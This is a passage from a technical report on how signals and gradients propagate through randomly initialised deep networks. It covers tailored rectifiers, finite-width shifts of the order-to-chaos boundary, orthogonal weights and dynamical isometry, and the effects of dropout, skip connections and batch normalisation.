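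The factor s is 1 for ReLU and falls to 0 as α approaches 1, so inputs converge more slowly when α is larger. To choose α for a network of L layers, one applies the map L times starting from c = 0 and adjusts α until the final correlation equals a target, such as 0.9 or 0.95. A target of 0.9 requires an α of about 0.43 at 50 layers and 0.57 at 100. With ordinary ReLU, two orthogonal inputs would reach a correlation of about 0.99 after 50 layers.

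On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compared these "tailored rectifiers" with ReLU at its critical point, in networks without shortcuts or normalisation. The table gives accuracy on validation images after 90 epochs, in per cent:

| Layers | Optimiser | ReLU on the boundary | Tailored rectifier | Standard ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 72.6 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| 50 | SGD | 63.7 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
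| 101 | K-FAC | 71.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |
| 101 | SGD | 41.6 | 70.0 | 77.9 |

The gain was largest for SGD at 101 layers, where the extra depth hurt ReLU most. Training the negative slope was less effective than choosing it in advance. With SGD and a trainable slope initialised at 0.25, the 101-layer network reached 66.3 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the method to smooth functions, and tanh improved from 55.7 to 69.5 per cent at 50 layers with SGD. That comparison may overstate the improvement. The paper gives σ_w = 1.302 and σ_b = 0.02 for the ordinary tanh network, but at this σ_w the boundary requires a σ_b of about 0.2. If 0.02 is not a misprint, the baseline was slightly chaotic. However, they also tried a weight variance of 1 without biases, which is on the boundary, and the results were worse than those they reported.

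For smooth functions, the method keeps χ₁ at 1 and sets the second derivative of the whole network's correlation map, evaluated at c = 1, to a chosen value. In a plain network this derivative equals 2κL. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which correspond to a κL between 0.1 and 0.25. Their networks worked well with much less compression than Caesar's limit of κL = 2 allows. They were convolutional and trained on a harder dataset, so the best κL may depend on the task and the architecture.

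### Mixing two activation functions

Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, tried to combine ReLU's constant signal size with the smoothness needed for some applications, such as solving differential equations by differentiating the network. They permanently assigned each neuron either tanh or Swish at random. They used no biases and set the weight variance so that very small signals keep their size to a first approximation. Under these conditions, tanh shrinks signals and Swish makes them grow, so some mixture of the two should balance these effects.

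In a wide network that mixes tanh and Swish neurons, the variance map is the weighted average of the maps for the two activations. For small signals, the term after the linear one has a coefficient proportional to −2 for tanh and 3/16 for Swish, so the two cancel when 32/35 (about 0.91) of the neurons use Swish. In simulations with 20 layers of 500 neurons and inputs of variance 1, the signal size stayed level when the fraction of Swish neurons was about 0.83. Lesser and Chowdhury attribute the difference to the size of the inputs. Their correction for input size is in the right direction but too large to be accurate for these inputs.

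The balance is more delicate than ReLU's, which holds for signals of every size. At a Swish fraction of 0.83, the infinite-width variance map has an unstable fixed point at a signal size of about 2, so smaller signals slowly fade and larger ones grow. A constant signal size also does not stop inputs from becoming alike, because both functions are curved and κ is positive.

Lesser and Chowdhury trained networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and the best mixtures of activation functions were close to the predicted balance. But these networks had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and signals can cross two layers at almost any reasonable setting. The experiments therefore suggest that mixing them can help, but not that it helps by carrying signals deeper.

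## Finite width and orthogonal weights

The phase boundaries calculated so far are exact only for infinitely wide networks. At finite width, fluctuations that accumulate with depth shift the edge of chaos and make networks with the same variances behave differently. Orthogonal weight matrices remove most of these fluctuations. In deep, narrow networks, using them helps training much more than correcting the weight variance.

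### Depth divided by width

Place the example network on its infinite-width boundary, at a weight variance of 1.76 and a bias variance of 0.05. An infinitely wide layer would leave a small squared distance between two inputs unchanged. A layer of N neurons multiplies it by

σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² η_j²

where η_j is the difference between the two pre-activations at neuron j, scaled to have variance 1. The terms vary from neuron to neuron, and the relative variance of their average is about 3/N in this network. The factor therefore has a standard deviation of about 22 per cent at a width of 64 and 5.5 per cent at a width of 1,000.

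These factors multiply, so it is easier to follow the logarithm of the distance, to which each layer adds a random step. If the steps were independent, the logarithm would have a variance of about 3L/N after L layers. Caesar obtains about 4L/N, because the signal size also fluctuates and takes a few layers to return to q*. After 96 layers of width 64, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.4, so squared distances commonly differ from the typical value by a factor of 12. At a width of 1,000, the factor is only 1.9.

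The spread depends on depth and width only through their ratio, L/N, so a 96-layer network of width 64 is about as noisy as a 1,500-layer network of width 1,000. The same ratio limits how well the last layer preserves the similarity between two inputs. In Caesar's measurements on 40-layer tanh networks with small signals, the final correlation of a pair of inputs carried about 0.8 bits of information about their initial correlation at width 64, and 2.0 bits at width 512.

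### Typical networks and averages over networks

Caesar gives an example in which each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean of the two factors is 1, so the average squared distance over all networks stays at its starting value at any depth. But 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so in a network that draws both factors equally often, the squared distance shrinks by 1 per cent every two layers. After 1,000 layers, the squared distance in a typical network is 0.7 per cent of its starting value. Only about one network in twenty has a squared distance above the starting value, but a few of these distances are large enough to keep the average from falling.

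At finite width, the setting that preserves the average distance differs from the one that preserves the typical distance. The two settings coincide at infinite width because all networks behave alike there. Someone who trains a single network will usually get a typical one, so the typical distance is the more useful guide.

### The random walk of the distance

One layer multiplies the squared distance by χ₁(1 + ε), where ε has mean zero and a variance of about 3/N. The logarithm of the squared distance therefore changes by ln χ₁ + ln(1 + ε). For small ε, ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, so its average is about minus half the variance of ε. The logarithm thus falls slightly on average even when χ₁ is exactly 1.

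To calculate the size of this effect, let P be the average of φ′² and P₄ the average of φ′⁴, both at the steady signal size. The quantity φ′²η² has mean P and mean square 3P₄, since the fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable averages 3. The relative variance of an average over N neurons is therefore (3P₄/P² − 1)/N. In the example network, P is 0.568 and P₄ is 0.433, so the relative variance is 3.03/N, and minus half of it is −1.51/N.

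Two smaller effects add to it. The signal size fluctuates around q*, which changes how many neurons saturate, and the difference between the two inputs becomes slightly aligned with the signal itself. Caesar includes both and finds that the logarithm of the squared distance performs a random walk with an average step, or drift, of

ln χ₁ + a₁/N

where a₁ is −1.68 for the example network. It is −1 for a linear network and −2.5 for ReLU.

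The calculation assumes that the signal size settles in far fewer than N layers. For tanh, this requires q* to be much larger than 1/(2N), so the formula fails for very small signals in narrow networks. Caesar checked the formula by simulating two inputs, drawing N correlated pairs of Gaussian numbers per layer instead of weight matrices, which is sufficient when the weights are Gaussian. At widths of 64 and 256, the simulated drift agreed with the formula to within 2 per cent for q* between 0.02 and 1.

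The final distance also varies between pairs of inputs within a single network. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 networks with 200 layers of width 64, all on the infinite-width boundary. About 40 per cent of the variance in the final log distance came from differences between networks and 60 per cent from differences between pairs within a network. The distance shrank for 93 per cent of the pairs.

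### The shifted boundary

The typical distance stays constant when the drift is zero, which requires ln χ₁ = −a₁/N. Since a₁ is negative, χ₁ must be slightly above 1, so the boundary lies at a larger weight variance than in an infinitely wide network.

For the example network at N = 64, ln χ₁ must equal 1.68/64 = 0.026, so χ₁ must be about 1.027. With the bias variance fixed at 0.05, ln χ₁ rises by only about 0.21 per unit of weight variance, because larger weights also increase q* and saturate more neurons. The weight variance must therefore increase by 0.026/0.21, or about 0.12, which moves its critical value from 1.761 to 1.884. At this bias variance, the shift is about 8/N, or 0.03 at a width of 256 and 0.008 at 1,000.

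In simulations at width 64, the drift changed sign at a shift of 0.14 instead of the predicted 0.12. The prediction comes from a first-order formula whose relative error falls as 1/N. At widths of 256 and above, Caesar found no significant difference between the simulations and the formula. The formula also assumes Gaussian weights. Uniform weights add another term of order 1/N, which he did not calculate for tanh.

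The shift matters when the depth is comparable to the width. At width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8 per cent of its value at the output when the weight variance is on the infinite-width boundary, and 83 per cent when the weight variance is 1.884.

Without biases the shift is larger, because χ₁ barely rises above 1 as the weight variance increases from 1. This shift falls only as 1/√N. The critical weight variance is 1.31 at a width of 64 and 1.13 at 256, compared with 1 at infinite width.

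### Why calculations and simulations disagreed

Before Caesar's paper, calculations and simulations gave conflicting results on whether finite width moves the boundary. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) and Terin (2026) calculated finite-width corrections and found the critical point unchanged at the order they considered. In simulations, Tamai and colleagues, Vock and Meisel, and others found the transition at a larger weight variance than in the infinite-width limit, with the difference shrinking as width increased.

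One reason is that the calculations described averages over networks, whereas simulations follow individual networks. If the logarithm of the squared distance is roughly Gaussian with variance 4L/N, the average distance exceeds the typical one by a factor of e^(2L/N). On the infinite-width boundary, the typical distance shrinks as e^(−1.68L/N), so the average grows as about e^(0.32L/N). Preserving the average therefore requires a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width value, while preserving the typical distance requires one above it. For gradients at a width of 64, 96 layers reduced the median to 8 per cent of its starting value but raised the mean to 1.6 times its starting value.

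The other reason is that the calculations were series in powers of depth over width, L/N. A boundary shift of order 1/N multiplies the distance by e^(cL/N) for some constant c, and the series for this factor begins 1 + cL/N. In a shallow network, the second term looks like a small correction to the signal at an unchanged critical point. It becomes recognisable as exponential growth or decay only when L is comparable to N, where a few terms are no longer enough. Grosvenor and Jefferson advised scepticism about their conclusion because their theory breaks down at the critical point, and Terin acknowledged that higher orders might move that point.

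Fluctuations between networks slow the decay of the average 1 − c for nearly identical inputs but speed it up for distant ones. This explains a result that seems to contradict the account above: Tamai and colleagues averaged 1 − c over 10,000 networks and found that it fell faster than infinite-width theory predicts. Their two inputs started out orthogonal, so the curvature of the correlation map mattered. Each layer reduces 1 − c by κ(1 − c)², and when networks differ, the average of (1 − c)² is larger than the square of the average 1 − c, so the average falls faster.

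### Scaling laws near the boundary

Two signals that become identical in one layer remain identical in all later layers. Physicists call this an absorbing state, meaning one that a system can enter but not leave, such as a population in which an infection has died out. Tamai and colleagues showed that random networks near the edge of chaos follow the scaling laws of phase transitions into such a state.

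For very wide fully connected networks with tanh-like activation functions, their law is

1 − c ≈ (1/(κℓ)) f(κℓζτ)

where ℓ is the layer, τ is the distance of σ_w from its critical value, and κ and ζ are constants that depend on the activation function and the point on the boundary. The function f is the same for the whole class. When they rescaled the curves for several activation functions and weight sizes in this way, all of them fell on a single curve, apart from the first few layers. The law also implies that the correlation depth is inversely proportional to τ close to the boundary, so halving the distance to the boundary doubles the depth that a signal can cross.

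On the boundary between the two phases, the neural tangent kernel depends on depth mainly through κL. If κL is very small, the kernel is nearly the same for all pairs of inputs and learning is slow, as in the ordered phase. If κL is very large, the network makes nearly the same prediction for every new input, as in the chaotic phase.

For finite widths, Tamai and colleagues measured 1 − c at the infinite-width critical point in networks with 50 to 400 neurons per layer. Multiplied by N and plotted against ℓ/N, the results again fell on one curve. An equation with one additional term described them well:

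d(1 − c)/dℓ = −(μ/N)(1 − c) − κ(1 − c)²

The constant μ had to be fitted and was 0.66 at a bias variance of 0.09. They conclude that infinite-width theory is a reasonable approximation when N is at least μL, which is 66 neurons per layer for a 100-layer network. This minimum width is too small for a single network. μ describes an average over networks, so it differs from a₁, and at this depth and width the typical distance between nearby inputs shrinks more than tenfold.

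Convolutional networks behave differently because their neurons interact only with neighbours. With infinitely many channels (the separate feature maps in each layer), they have the same phase diagram as fully connected networks, but a change to a single pixel dies out in the ordered phase and spreads at a constant speed in the chaotic phase. At the critical point it spreads diffusively, over a distance that grows as √ℓ.

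Tamai and colleagues found that scaling in convolutional networks with only 5 or 10 channels matched directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads randomly between neighbouring sites and may die out. The exponents of that model imply that 1 − c decays at the critical point as about ℓ^(−0.16) for one-dimensional inputs and ℓ^(−0.45) for images, rather than as 1/ℓ. A hundredfold increase in depth would roughly halve the difference between two one-dimensional inputs, whereas in a wide fully connected network it would reduce the difference a hundredfold. The evidence is numerical, and the researchers chose the critical σ_w to make the curves coincide. Their values, 1.408 and 1.404, were slightly above the infinite-width value of 1.396.

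### An exact result for leaky ReLU

*Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) proves that in leaky ReLU networks without biases, the logarithm of the signal's length behaves like a sum of independent random steps. This logarithm divided by the depth converges to a constant λ, the Lyapunov exponent. The fluctuations of the logarithm become Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the depth. The signal vanishes if λ is negative and explodes if it is positive.

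With Gaussian weights this exponent has an exact formula at every width. Multiplying the input of a leaky ReLU layer by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and Gaussian weights favour no direction. The ratio of a layer's output length to its input length therefore has the same distribution for every input, so λ is the average logarithm of that ratio. If σ is the standard deviation of a single weight and α is the slope for negative inputs, then

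λ = ln σ + ∫₀^∞ (e^(−t) − [½(1 + 2t)^(−1/2) + ½(1 + 2α²t)^(−1/2)]^N) / (2t) dt

He's rule keeps the average squared length of the signal constant at any width, but λ is negative at every finite width. For two neurons per layer and a slope of 0.1, λ is about −0.82, so the typical length falls by more than half in each layer. As the width grows, λ approaches zero, which justifies the rule for wide networks.

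Kogler and colleagues propose choosing the weight variance that makes λ zero. Even then, the length of the signal varies between networks by factors of order e^(√L). They therefore also suggest drawing a number of candidate networks proportional to √L and keeping one whose output length is close to 1. The theorem does not extend to ordinary ReLU, where a layer whose pre-activations are all negative sets the signal to zero permanently.

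They report that this initialisation improves learning. Any gain must come from the size of the signals and gradients, because rescaling all the weights of a bias-free leaky ReLU network leaves the angles between its signals unchanged. Caesar tested the corresponding correction for ordinary ReLU at a width of 64, where it raises the weight variance from 2 to 2.08. Accuracy on MNIST rose from 91.0 to 92.0 per cent with 32 layers, but with 96 layers it stayed below 50 per cent with or without the correction.

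### Orthogonal weights

Orthogonal initialisation sets a layer's weights to a random rotation or reflection multiplied by σ_w. The infinite-width boundary is the same as for independent Gaussian weights, because it depends only on averages. At finite width, a Gaussian matrix scales a vector's length by a random factor, whereas an orthogonal matrix scales it by exactly σ_w, so only the activation function still causes fluctuations.

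In the example network, orthogonal weights remove roughly three quarters of the variance of the one-layer factor, and Caesar calculates that a₁ changes from −1.68 to −0.51. In his simulations, the shift of the boundary was about a quarter of its size with Gaussian weights. The measured drift was 13 to 18 per cent weaker than his formula predicts, and he has not explained the discrepancy. In a linear network with orthogonal weights, the shift disappears.

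### Dynamical isometry

Researchers first became interested in orthogonal weights because of dynamical isometry. A network has this property if the singular values of its input-output Jacobian, which are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, are all close to 1. Every gradient then roughly keeps its length as it passes back through the layers. The stretch factor doesn't guarantee this because it averages over directions, and a network can preserve the average while greatly enlarging some directions and nearly erasing others.

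*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) calculates the whole distribution of singular values for wide networks. With Gaussian weights, the spread grows with depth even on the edge of chaos. In a linear network of L layers, the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance L, and the largest is about eL. At 100 layers, the network stretches one direction by a factor of about 16 and shrinks others almost to zero.

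In a linear network, orthogonal weights make every singular value 1, which solves the problem completely. In a nonlinear network, the slopes of the activation function also matter. Pennington and colleagues worked this out for ReLU and hard tanh, whose slopes are 0 or 1. A ReLU layer blocks about half the directions whatever the signal size, so ReLU networks cannot achieve dynamical isometry. In a hard-tanh network, the fraction p of neurons with slope 1 approaches 1 as the signal shrinks, and the largest singular value starts to grow only when the depth exceeds about p/(1 − p). At a signal size of 0.14, fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons have slope 0, so this growth starts at about 130 layers.

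They then trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10. They compared tanh at weight variances of 1.05 and 2 with ReLU at 2, each with Gaussian and orthogonal weights. The networks' ranking by learning speed was the same for several optimisers and closely matched how near their largest singular value was to 1. Networks close to dynamical isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than the others. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues applied these ideas to convolutional networks. According to Kogler and colleagues, this made it possible to train one with 10,000 layers.

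### The limit of infinite depth

The slow decay of gradients at the zero-bias critical point also rules out dynamical isometry there at infinite depth. Combette and colleagues proved that this holds even with orthogonal weights. Pennington and colleagues had assumed that the signal size settles quickly at q*, but at the zero-bias critical point it keeps shrinking, which affects the product of the slopes.

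The two results apply to different limits. At this point, a small initial signal size q₀ shrinks to about q₀/(1 + 2q₀ℓ) after ℓ layers, and multiplying the average squared slopes gives a mean squared singular value of about 1/(1 + 2q₀L). With 100 layers, this is 0.33 for q₀ = 0.01 and 0.83 for q₀ = 0.001. A network of any fixed depth can therefore come close to isometry if its signals are small enough, but it is then almost linear. If the input size is fixed, the network loses isometry as depth grows.

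Orthogonal weights still limit the spread around the falling mean. Combette and colleagues showed that the standard deviation of the squared singular values, divided by their mean, grows as √L with Gaussian weights and stays bounded with orthogonal ones. In simulated sine networks of width 256, the predictions held to a depth of about 256 layers for Gaussian weights and beyond that for orthogonal ones.

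They estimate similar behaviour for correlations, where the relative error at layer ℓ is of order √(ℓ/N) with Gaussian weights and 1/√N with orthogonal ones. At layer 256 of a network of width 256, this is of order 1 for Gaussian weights and about 6 per cent for orthogonal ones. The estimate makes simplifying assumptions, such as that errors in different layers are independent, but a simulation supports it. When they sent points on a torus through a sine network of width 512, orthogonal weights largely preserved the torus's shape, while Gaussian weights distorted it more and more with depth.

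The network can still learn even though its Jacobian decays. In the neural tangent kernel of a tanh network, layer ℓ contributes a signal of size 1/(2ℓ), multiplied by the squared gain from that layer to the output, which is about ℓ/L. The product is about 1/(2L) for every layer, so the sum over L layers neither vanishes nor explodes. Combette and colleagues prove that the kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the inputs at the last layer. Inputs that the network still represents as similar there therefore influence each other most during training.

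### Training at width 64

Caesar turned his results into an initialisation rule called Crinit. It uses the largest q* within his compression limit, moves the weight variance to the finite-width boundary and sets the first layer's weights so that the signal starts at q*. To test it, he trained tanh and ReLU networks of width 64 on MNIST for two epochs, without normalisation or skip connections. For each rule, he picked the best of three learning rates in a pilot run, then trained 100 new networks at each depth.

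| Initialisation | Test accuracy, 32 layers (%) | Test accuracy, 96 layers (%) | Networks reaching 85% training accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, LeCun (σ_w² = 1) | 94.4 | 71.3 | 10 |
| tanh, He (σ_w² = 2) | 93.9 | 56.7 | 0 |
| tanh, infinite-width boundary | 95.1 | 89.3 | 88 |
| tanh, Crinit | 95.2 | 90.3 | 91 |
| tanh, orthogonal, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 100 |
| tanh, orthogonal, Crinit | 95.8 | 95.5 | 100 |
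| ReLU, He | 91.0 | 49.1 | 0 |
| leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0 | 92.5 | 79 |

The last accuracy at 96 layers excludes 21 networks that diverged. With a third of the learning rate, none diverged and the average accuracy was 91.1 per cent.

All these rules work at 32 layers, but their accuracies differ at 96. The largest single improvement at 96 layers comes from changing Gaussian weights to orthogonal ones, which raises accuracy from 71.3 to 94.3 per cent with the same weight variance of 1. The typical signal in the Gaussian network shrinks by an additional factor of e^(−L/N), which orthogonal weights avoid.

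The correction for finite width makes very little difference. Networks on the infinite-width boundary, with the same first-layer rule and compression limit as Crinit, differed from it by 1 percentage point at 96 layers, which is within the statistical error. At 32 layers, Caesar compared 1,000 pairs of networks that shared random seeds. Their accuracies were equal to within 0.02 percentage points, although the corrected networks reached 85 per cent training accuracy in 4 per cent fewer steps. This is unsurprising, since the correction changed the weight variance by only 0.03 at 32 layers and 0.07 at 96.

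Most of Crinit's advantage over the standard rules with Gaussian weights therefore comes from its position on the boundary and from the first layer. Experiments on Fashion-MNIST separated these two effects. Crinit's first-layer weights are 2.2 times smaller than usual at 32 layers and 2.8 times smaller at 96. The size of a plain gradient step does not depend on the size of the weight, so small weights change faster relative to their size. With 96 layers, the small first layer gave a validation accuracy of 84.6 per cent, compared with 82.7 for a standard one. Scaling down the inputs instead of the weights produces the same initial signals but slower relative learning, and it gave only 82.5 per cent. The benefit of the small first layer thus comes from its faster learning, not from the size of the initial signal.

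Caesar also tuned the weight variance of the standard rules. In twelve comparisons on Fashion-MNIST, Crinit was significantly more accurate than the tuned rules in eight and tied in four. With a first layer of standard size, it was more accurate in only two, tied in nine and less accurate in one. For tanh networks without biases, the best weight variances found were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted finite-width value of 1.31. This only weakly supports the shifted boundary, because the search tried no values between those two, and because a larger weight variance also makes the network more nonlinear.

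Tanh with Gaussian weights has no good setting in very deep, narrow networks. At a width of 32 and a depth of 96, the infinite-width boundary point shrinks the typical squared distance by a factor of about 36. The finite-width point avoids this, but compresses differences in similarity by almost twice as much as the limit allows. Accuracy was 68.4 per cent at the first point and 66.0 per cent at the second. Crinit's leaky ReLU, which has no steady signal size to maintain, reached 89.4 per cent accuracy in the 78 of 100 networks that did not diverge.

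## Dropout, skip connections, normalisation and attention

So far, this report has described the boundary between order and chaos in networks made only of weights and activation functions. Most deep networks in use also have other components, which change the variance map, the correlation map or both. Some of these components remove the boundary, and others make the weight variance matter much less.

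### Dropout removes the critical point

Dropout is a method for reducing overfitting that sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Let ρ be the probability of keeping an activation. Schoenholz and colleagues call ρ the dropout rate, although a larger ρ means less dropout. Dropout also divides the remaining activations by ρ, which leaves each activation's expected value unchanged.

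Their mean square does change. An activation φ becomes φ/ρ with probability ρ and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is φ²/ρ, and the variance map becomes

q_next = (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²

For a single input, dropout acts like a larger weight variance. Two inputs have independent random masks, so both copies of a given activation survive with probability ρ². This factor cancels the two divisions by ρ, so the covariance map is unchanged.

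Now pass the same image through the network twice, with different masks. Dropout increases each signal's size but not the covariance between them, so a correlation of 1 falls to 1 − h in the next layer, where

h = (1 − ρ)(1 − σ_b²/q*)

Since h is positive whenever ρ is below 1, c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. The ordered phase was defined by convergence to that fixed point, so the boundary disappears with it. (If both passes shared a mask, as *Dropout Universality* points out, identical signals would remain identical.)

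The example network shows how little dropout this takes. If we lower its weight variance from 1.76 to 1.76ρ, the two changes cancel in the variance map and q* stays at 0.57. Iterating the correlation map then gives:

| Keep probability ρ | Final correlation c* | Correlation depth ξ_c | 6ξ_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 14 | 87 |
| 0.98 | 0.69 | 10 | 63 |
| 0.94 | 0.52 | 6 | 36 |

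All pairs of inputs converge to the same correlation c*, so several correlation depths into the network, two passes of the same photograph differ as much as photographs of different things.

Schoenholz and colleagues repeated their MNIST training runs at these three values of ρ. Even very weak dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ_c predicted the trainable region well in all three cases.

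These runs also helped distinguish two possible causes of failed training. Without dropout, ξ_c equals the gradient scale in the ordered phase, so either could have been the cause. With dropout, the two scales differ. The mean squared gradient is multiplied at each layer by (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ′²], which is exactly 1 at a weight variance of 1.76ρ, so gradients keep their size at any depth. If only gradient size mattered, networks near that setting should have trained at 300 layers. They failed because the correlations between inputs, and between the gradients of different inputs, had decayed.

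### How much depth a given amount of dropout costs

*Dropout Universality* works out how ξ_c depends on h when dropout is weak. If the activation function is smooth and the correlation map has a slope of 1 at c = 1, dropout adds one term, h, to the map's Taylor expansion around that point:

1 − c_next = h + (1 − c) − κ(1 − c)²

At the fixed point, dropout separates the signals as fast as the curvature of the map brings them together, so 1 − c* = √(h/κ). The slope there is 1 − 2√(κh), so ξ_c is about 1/(2√(κh)). For ReLU, the kink replaces the squared term in the map's expansion with one proportional to (1 − c)^(3/2), and ξ_c grows only as h^(−1/3) when h decreases.

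Reducing the dropped fraction tenfold therefore makes ξ_c 3.2 times as long in a smooth network but only 2.2 times as long in a ReLU network. With 1 per cent of activations dropped, ξ_c is about 6 layers in a ReLU network without biases, compared with 14 in the tanh network. With 10 per cent dropped, ξ_c in the ReLU network is 2.3 layers, so ordinary amounts of dropout rule out deep plain ReLU networks.

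The same formulas suggest concentrating dropout in some layers rather than spreading it evenly. In a smooth network, each layer's decay rate is proportional to √h, which is concave, so spreading a fixed total amount of dropout evenly gives the fastest decay. Dropping 20 per cent in half the layers instead of 10 per cent in all of them lengthens the effective correlation depth by a factor of about 1.4 in a smooth network and 1.6 in a ReLU network.

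This calculation does not depend on which layers have dropout. *Dropout Universality* chooses the earliest layers for a separate reason, which is that a mask near the input disturbs every layer above it and so regularises more of the network. The paper calls this a heuristic. Another reasonable heuristic, measuring the disturbance only at the output, would favour late masks.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a six-layer fully connected network had 20 per cent dropout in three layers and none in the others. Moving the dropout from the first three layers to the last three raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 39.5 per cent. Compared with even dropout of the same average strength, early dropout cut the final test loss of fully connected networks by 18 to 35 per cent. But most of this difference arose late in training, when the networks with even dropout were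 overfitting. At each run's best epoch, the reduction was only 1.4 to 2.5 per cent.

The block experiment supports placing the block early, but it does not test the theory of ξ_c, which predicts the same result wherever the block is placed. A signal can also propagate through six layers at these dropout rates. Training also soon changes the correlations. In a twelve-layer network with 0.1 per cent dropout, the mean correlation between different images at the last layer fell from 0.90 to 0.76 over 35 epochs.

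A sensible adjustment is to multiply the critical weight variance by ρ. If a ReLU network keeps a weight variance of 2 with ρ = 0.9, its signal grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per layer, or nearly 200 over 50 layers. The drawback of the adjustment is that dropout is switched off after training, and the adjusted network then shrinks its signals. Neither effect is serious in networks of about ten layers.

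### Skip connections turn exponentials into slower curves

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer only has to compute a correction. Networks built this way are called residual networks. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed a fully connected version in which each block computes

x_next = x + V φ(W x + b) + a

The vector x is the stream, which runs through the whole network, and the rest is the branch. W and V are random matrices with weight variances σ_w² and σ_v², and the biases b and a have variances σ_b² and σ_a².

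Let p be the mean square of the stream. Because V is random with mean zero, the branch is uncorrelated with the stream and their mean squares add:

p_next = p + σ_v² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_a²,  where q = σ_w² p + σ_b²

Going backwards, the mean squared gradient g obeys

g = (1 + σ_v² σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²]) g_above

The 1 comes from the skip connection. It keeps the factor above 1 at every weight variance, so gradients cannot vanish as they propagate back through the residual stream. They can still explode, at a rate that depends on the activation function.

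With tanh, the branch can never add more than σ_v² + σ_a² to p, so the stream grows in proportion to the number of blocks ℓ. As it grows, more neurons saturate. Only those with pre-activations near zero still have an appreciable slope, and their share falls as 1/√q. The gradient factor is therefore 1 plus a term proportional to 1/√ℓ, and these terms add up to something proportional to √L. Over L blocks, the squared gradient grows roughly as e^(A√L), with

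A = (4/3) √(2/π) σ_v² σ_w / √(σ_v² + σ_a²)

Quadrupling the depth doubles the exponent, whereas it would quadruple it in a plain chaotic network.

Correlations also decay more slowly. After ℓ blocks the stream is a sum of about ℓ contributions of similar size, so the next branch supplies only 1/ℓ of the total, and its effect on the correlation shrinks as 1/ℓ. This turns exponential decay into a power law. Yang and Schoenholz proved that the correlation of the stream approaches its final value as ℓ^(−δ), with δ between 0.36 and 0.5 depending on the ratio of σ_a to σ_v. At δ = 0.36, about a fifth of an initial difference remains after 100 blocks. In the plain example network with a weight variance of 3.0, about one part in 100,000 remains after 100 layers.

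Random tanh residual networks have no setting like χ₁ = 1 that separates vanishing from exploding gradients. Yang and Schoenholz describe them as hovering near the edge of chaos because, at any practical depth, they are still far from the limit they approach as depth grows.

### Why the branches should shrink with depth

The weight variance still matters in a residual network, but its best value depends on the depth. For tanh, the exponent A√L is proportional to σ_w√L, so gradient growth stays the same across depths if σ_w²L is constant. Yang and Schoenholz tested this on MNIST with σ_v² = 1 and the two bias variances at 1/2. The curve σ_w²L = 145 traced the largest weight variance that still gave the best test accuracy at each depth. On that curve, a 50-block network has a weight variance of 2.9 and a 200-block network 0.73. The usual initialisation rules ignore depth, so they don't keep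 σ_w²L constant.

Growth is a more serious problem with ReLU, because the output of each residual branch grows with the stream. Without biases, each block multiplies both the stream's mean square, p, and the squared gradient by 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2. With He initialisation (σ_w² = 2) and σ_v² = 1, this factor is 2, so 50 blocks multiply p by about 10^15.

Reducing the branch variance in proportion to 1/L solves this. If σ_v²σ_w²/2 = a/L, the total growth is (1 + a/L)^L, which never exceeds e^a. At a = 1, the signal and the squared gradient grow by less than a factor of 2.72 at any depth. The change in correlation is also bounded. Under the ReLU correlation map, still with a = 1, two orthogonal inputs reach a correlation of about 0.25 at any large depth, while a plain ReLU network brings them to 0.99 in 50 layers.

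In the ReLU experiments, Yang and Schoenholz found the best accuracy when growth was just short of causing numerical overflow, not where gradients were most stable. They attribute this to the distance between inputs, which grows along with the residual stream. Another reason may be that the weight gradients in these networks were the same size in every layer, because the activations shrink towards the input exactly as fast as the backpropagated gradient grows. Deeper networks still need smaller branches to keep total growth within a given limit. The networks were fully connected and had no normalisation, and Yang and Schoenholz warn that the results may not carry over to the residual networks used in practice.

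### Batch normalisation makes every network chaotic

Batch normalisation takes each neuron's pre-activations over the current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the weights also doubles the standard deviation, so the result is the same. A bias shifts every input's pre-activation equally, so subtracting the mean removes it. As *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* notes, the normalised signals therefore do not depend on σ_w² or σ_b².

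This might seem to solve the problem of choosing them, but the gradients explode instead. A short calculation for large batches shows why. Once the signals have settled, each normalised pre-activation is a standard Gaussian z across the batch. The next layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by σ_w² E[φ′(z)²]. The normalisation then divides it by the variance of the new pre-activations over the batch, which is σ_w² Var φ(z). The weight variance cancels, and the stretch factor is

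χ₁ = E[φ′(z)²] / Var φ(z)

For ReLU this factor is 0.5/(0.5 − 1/(2π)), or 1.467, and for tanh 0.464/0.394, or 1.18. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the numerator is never smaller than the denominator, and the two are equal only if φ is a straight line. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* proves the corresponding result for finite batches and nearly any activation function. With batches of B inputs, even a linear network has a factor of (B − 2)/(B − 3).

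In a plain tanh network on the edge of chaos, the biases offset the tendency of tanh to separate inputs. Batch normalisation subtracts whatever all the inputs have in common, including the biases, so nothing offsets that tendency any more.

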